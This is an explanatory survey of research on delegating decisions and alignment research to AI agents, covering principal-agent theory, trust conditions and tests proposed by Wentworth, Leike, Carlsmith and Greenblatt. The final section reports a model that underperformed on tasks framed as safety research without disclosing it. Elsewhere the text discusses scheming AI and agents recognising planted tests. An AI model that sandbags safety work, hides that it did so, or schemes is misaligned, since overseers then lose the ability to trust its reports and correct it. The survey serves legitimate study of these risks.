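Later papers apply the theory to AI agents more directly. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, consider systems in which one model gives parts of a job to others. The supervising model doesn't see everything its subordinates have read, cannot interpret their internal workings, and may receive only part of their reasoning. Rauba and colleagues distinguish hidden information, such as an agent's true ability or goals, from hidden action, such as effort. Better screening helps with hidden information, and monitoring or payment by results helps with hidden action.

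A gold mine example illustrates payment by results. The mine yields either $2,000 or $500 worth of gold, and the chance of the larger find is two in three if the miner works hard and one in three if he doesn't. The owner cannot see how hard he works. Without a bonus, he takes it easy and she earns $1,000 on average. If she pays him $100 for a $2,000 find, he works hard and she earns about $1,433 on average after the bonus. She can do this without knowing anything about mining, as long as she can see how much gold he finds. Someone who delegates a safety review may never see a comparable result.

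Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, ask when a principal should delegate if she is unsure of both the agent's beliefs and its values. Suppose first that it shares her values. She should let it decide everything only if she "totally trusts" it, which means that

E(X, given that the agent expects X to be at least t) ≥ t

for every quantity X and every threshold t. In words, if she learned that the agent expected a project to earn at least £1 million, she would expect at least £1 million too, and the same would hold for anything else it might estimate.

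Total trust doesn't require the agent to be certain. In one of the paper's examples, the world is in one of two states, which the principal considers equally likely. The agent gives the true state a probability of 80% if it is the first and 90% if it is the second. The principal has to bet on the state, winning 1 if she is right and losing 1 if she is wrong. By herself she would gain nothing on average, but if she lets the agent choose, she gains 1 every time, because it always considers the true state more likely.

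If the agent's values may differ from those of the person delegating to it, the requirement for delegating every decision becomes much stricter. She would have to agree with its preferences between any two actions once she learned its beliefs and aims. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that delegating everything requires near-perfect alignment, while delegating particular kinds of decision can make sense with much less.

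A simple example shows why the stakes matter so much. Suppose a right decision is worth 1 and a wrong one costs 1. The manager is right 60% of the time, so she earns 0.2 on average. An agent that shares her aims is right 90% of the time and earns her 0.8. But there is a chance q that it pursues something else and causes a loss of L. She should delegate if

(1 − q) × 0.8 − q × L > 0.2

| Loss if the agent pursues something else | Highest chance of this she should accept |
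|---|---|
| 1 | 33% |
| 10 | 5.6% |
| 100 | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.06% |

She could sensibly let the same agent choose a supplier but not run a power station. In the bottom row, she would need evidence that the agent pursues other aims in fewer than one in 1,600 decisions. Planted tasks could hardly provide this evidence if the agent might recognise them.

Herrmann and colleagues add that delegating can change which decisions arise. An agent with more abilities has more options, such as sophisticated manipulation, and may start high-stakes negotiations that a person would never have entered. A manager who has measured the agent's performance on the problems she would face herself may therefore have measured the wrong thing. She can use the framework to decide how to apply her estimates of an agent's ability and aims, but she has to get those estimates elsewhere.

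### Should developers delegate alignment research?

The largest disagreement about delegation is over alignment research. If AI progress is fast, people may not have enough time to work out how to make much more capable systems safe, and AI could do the research sooner. But people would then be relying on reports from AI systems about whether AI systems are safe.

Wentworth opposes this plan in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023). He compares developers to the client in a comedy sketch who asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink. A better expert would not solve the problem, because the problem is the client's ignorance. For the same reason, Wentworth thinks it would not solve the developers' problem to train the AI researcher further or have a second model criticise it.

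Wentworth gives the example of someone who asks a simple language model whether people will be happy with a plan's results. The model produces whatever text would probably follow such a question on the internet. A colleague examines its internal activity and correctly reports that it isn't trying to deceive anyone. The boss then trusts the answer, although the model never assessed the plan. Wentworth expects real mistakes to be subtler, and thinks developers won't fix them by trial and error because they won't notice them.

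A commenter objected that this argument would also count against delegating the design of modern phones and aeroplanes, which no chief executive could design alone. Wentworth answered that delegation mostly works when the product is fairly standard and other experts can recognise bad work. Another commenter pointed out that President Kennedy didn't need to understand rockets to see whether astronauts had returned from the Moon. Wentworth largely accepted this, and both agreed that alignment has no such visible test of success. He recommends that people who hope to delegate alignment research learn more about alignment first, since even partial knowledge would help them notice errors.

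In 2022, Jan Leike argued for delegating alignment research to a "minimal viable product", a system just capable and trustworthy enough to do that research better than people can. The system would not have to be safe at every level of ability, because its first job would be to help align its successor. People could still check its work if, as he argues, evaluating research is easier than doing it.

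In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith develops the idea by dividing the research into two kinds. People can check the first kind with experiments or formal proofs, and AI could do much of it. The results might then help people automate the second kind, which Carlsmith calls conceptual research. He thinks this has a real chance of success but could plausibly fail. Wentworth's objection applies mainly to conceptual research, because no experiment would show that it had gone wrong.

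*Training AI to do alignment research* suggests a way to bridge this gap. Developers would train several AI advisers on questions with factual answers, such as how a change in student loans will affect university enrolment, and then consult them about whether to release a model. Developers should defer to the advisers if tests show that they reach better conclusions than people. This approach relies on track records, which Goldman considers the best source of evidence, but a good record on student loans may not carry over to questions whose answers nobody can score.

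### Greenblatt's conditions

In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Greenblatt goes further than Leike and considers letting AI systems do almost everything, including building their successors and making strategic decisions. He calls this hugely risky and would much prefer more time for safety work, but thinks it may be the best available strategy if developers are in a great hurry.

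He would hand over only to systems that are not scheming, which means secretly working against the people they serve. The systems must also make a real effort on open-ended work that nobody can check, and have good enough judgement to do it well. He would choose systems only slightly more capable than the job requires, because weaker systems are easier to oversee and less likely to scheme. People could keep some tasks, such as strategy, until they could trust a later system with them.

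Greenblatt hopes the first systems will be good enough, even if imperfect, to make their successors more trustworthy, and that those successors will improve the next generation in turn. If the first systems start well, he thinks they have perhaps a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with a lead of about a month over competitors. That estimate assumes a good start, so it is little help in judging whether they will get one. For most of the essay, he sets aside scheming and other problems that could make tests misleading. A developer would have to solve those problems before it could know that his conditions held.

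### What would change their minds

If Wentworth is right, only reviewers who understand alignment will catch bad alignment research. To test this, researchers could plant serious flaws in half of 200 AI-written papers, have specialists spend weeks confirming the flaws, and give the papers to reviewers with different levels of alignment knowledge. If good programmers who knew little about alignment caught nearly as many flaws as the specialists, the client's ignorance could hardly be the main obstacle. The test would be unfair to Wentworth if it included only flaws that were easy to plant.

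Leike's case depends on reviewers being able to judge the work. A commenter on Wentworth's essay, Tor Økland Barstad, suggested testing whether AI systems can convince people of contradictory claims. The test doesn't require anyone to know which claim is true, because both can't be. Suppose reviewers accept the argument for one conclusion 90% of the time and an equally polished argument for its opposite 60% of the time. Even if the first conclusion is the true one, these reviewers' approval would raise a claim's chance of being true from 50% to only 60%. Such results would count heavily against letting these reviewers approve alignment research. If reviewers rarely accepted both sides, Leike's case would be stronger, though they might still share a mistaken belief that made the wrong side look obviously right.

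Greenblatt hopes that each generation of models will improve the next. Developers could test this on a small scale by having models train one series of small successors and people train another, then comparing how often each series makes false reports. If the rate rose across the series trained by models, that would be a bad sign even if the successors became more capable. GPT-6 Astra already seems to fail one of his conditions, because it did worse work when OpenAI presented a task as safety research and didn't disclose that it had done so. Evidence that this gap in quality had closed would be more convincing if it came from tasks the model had no reason to think anyone was measuring.
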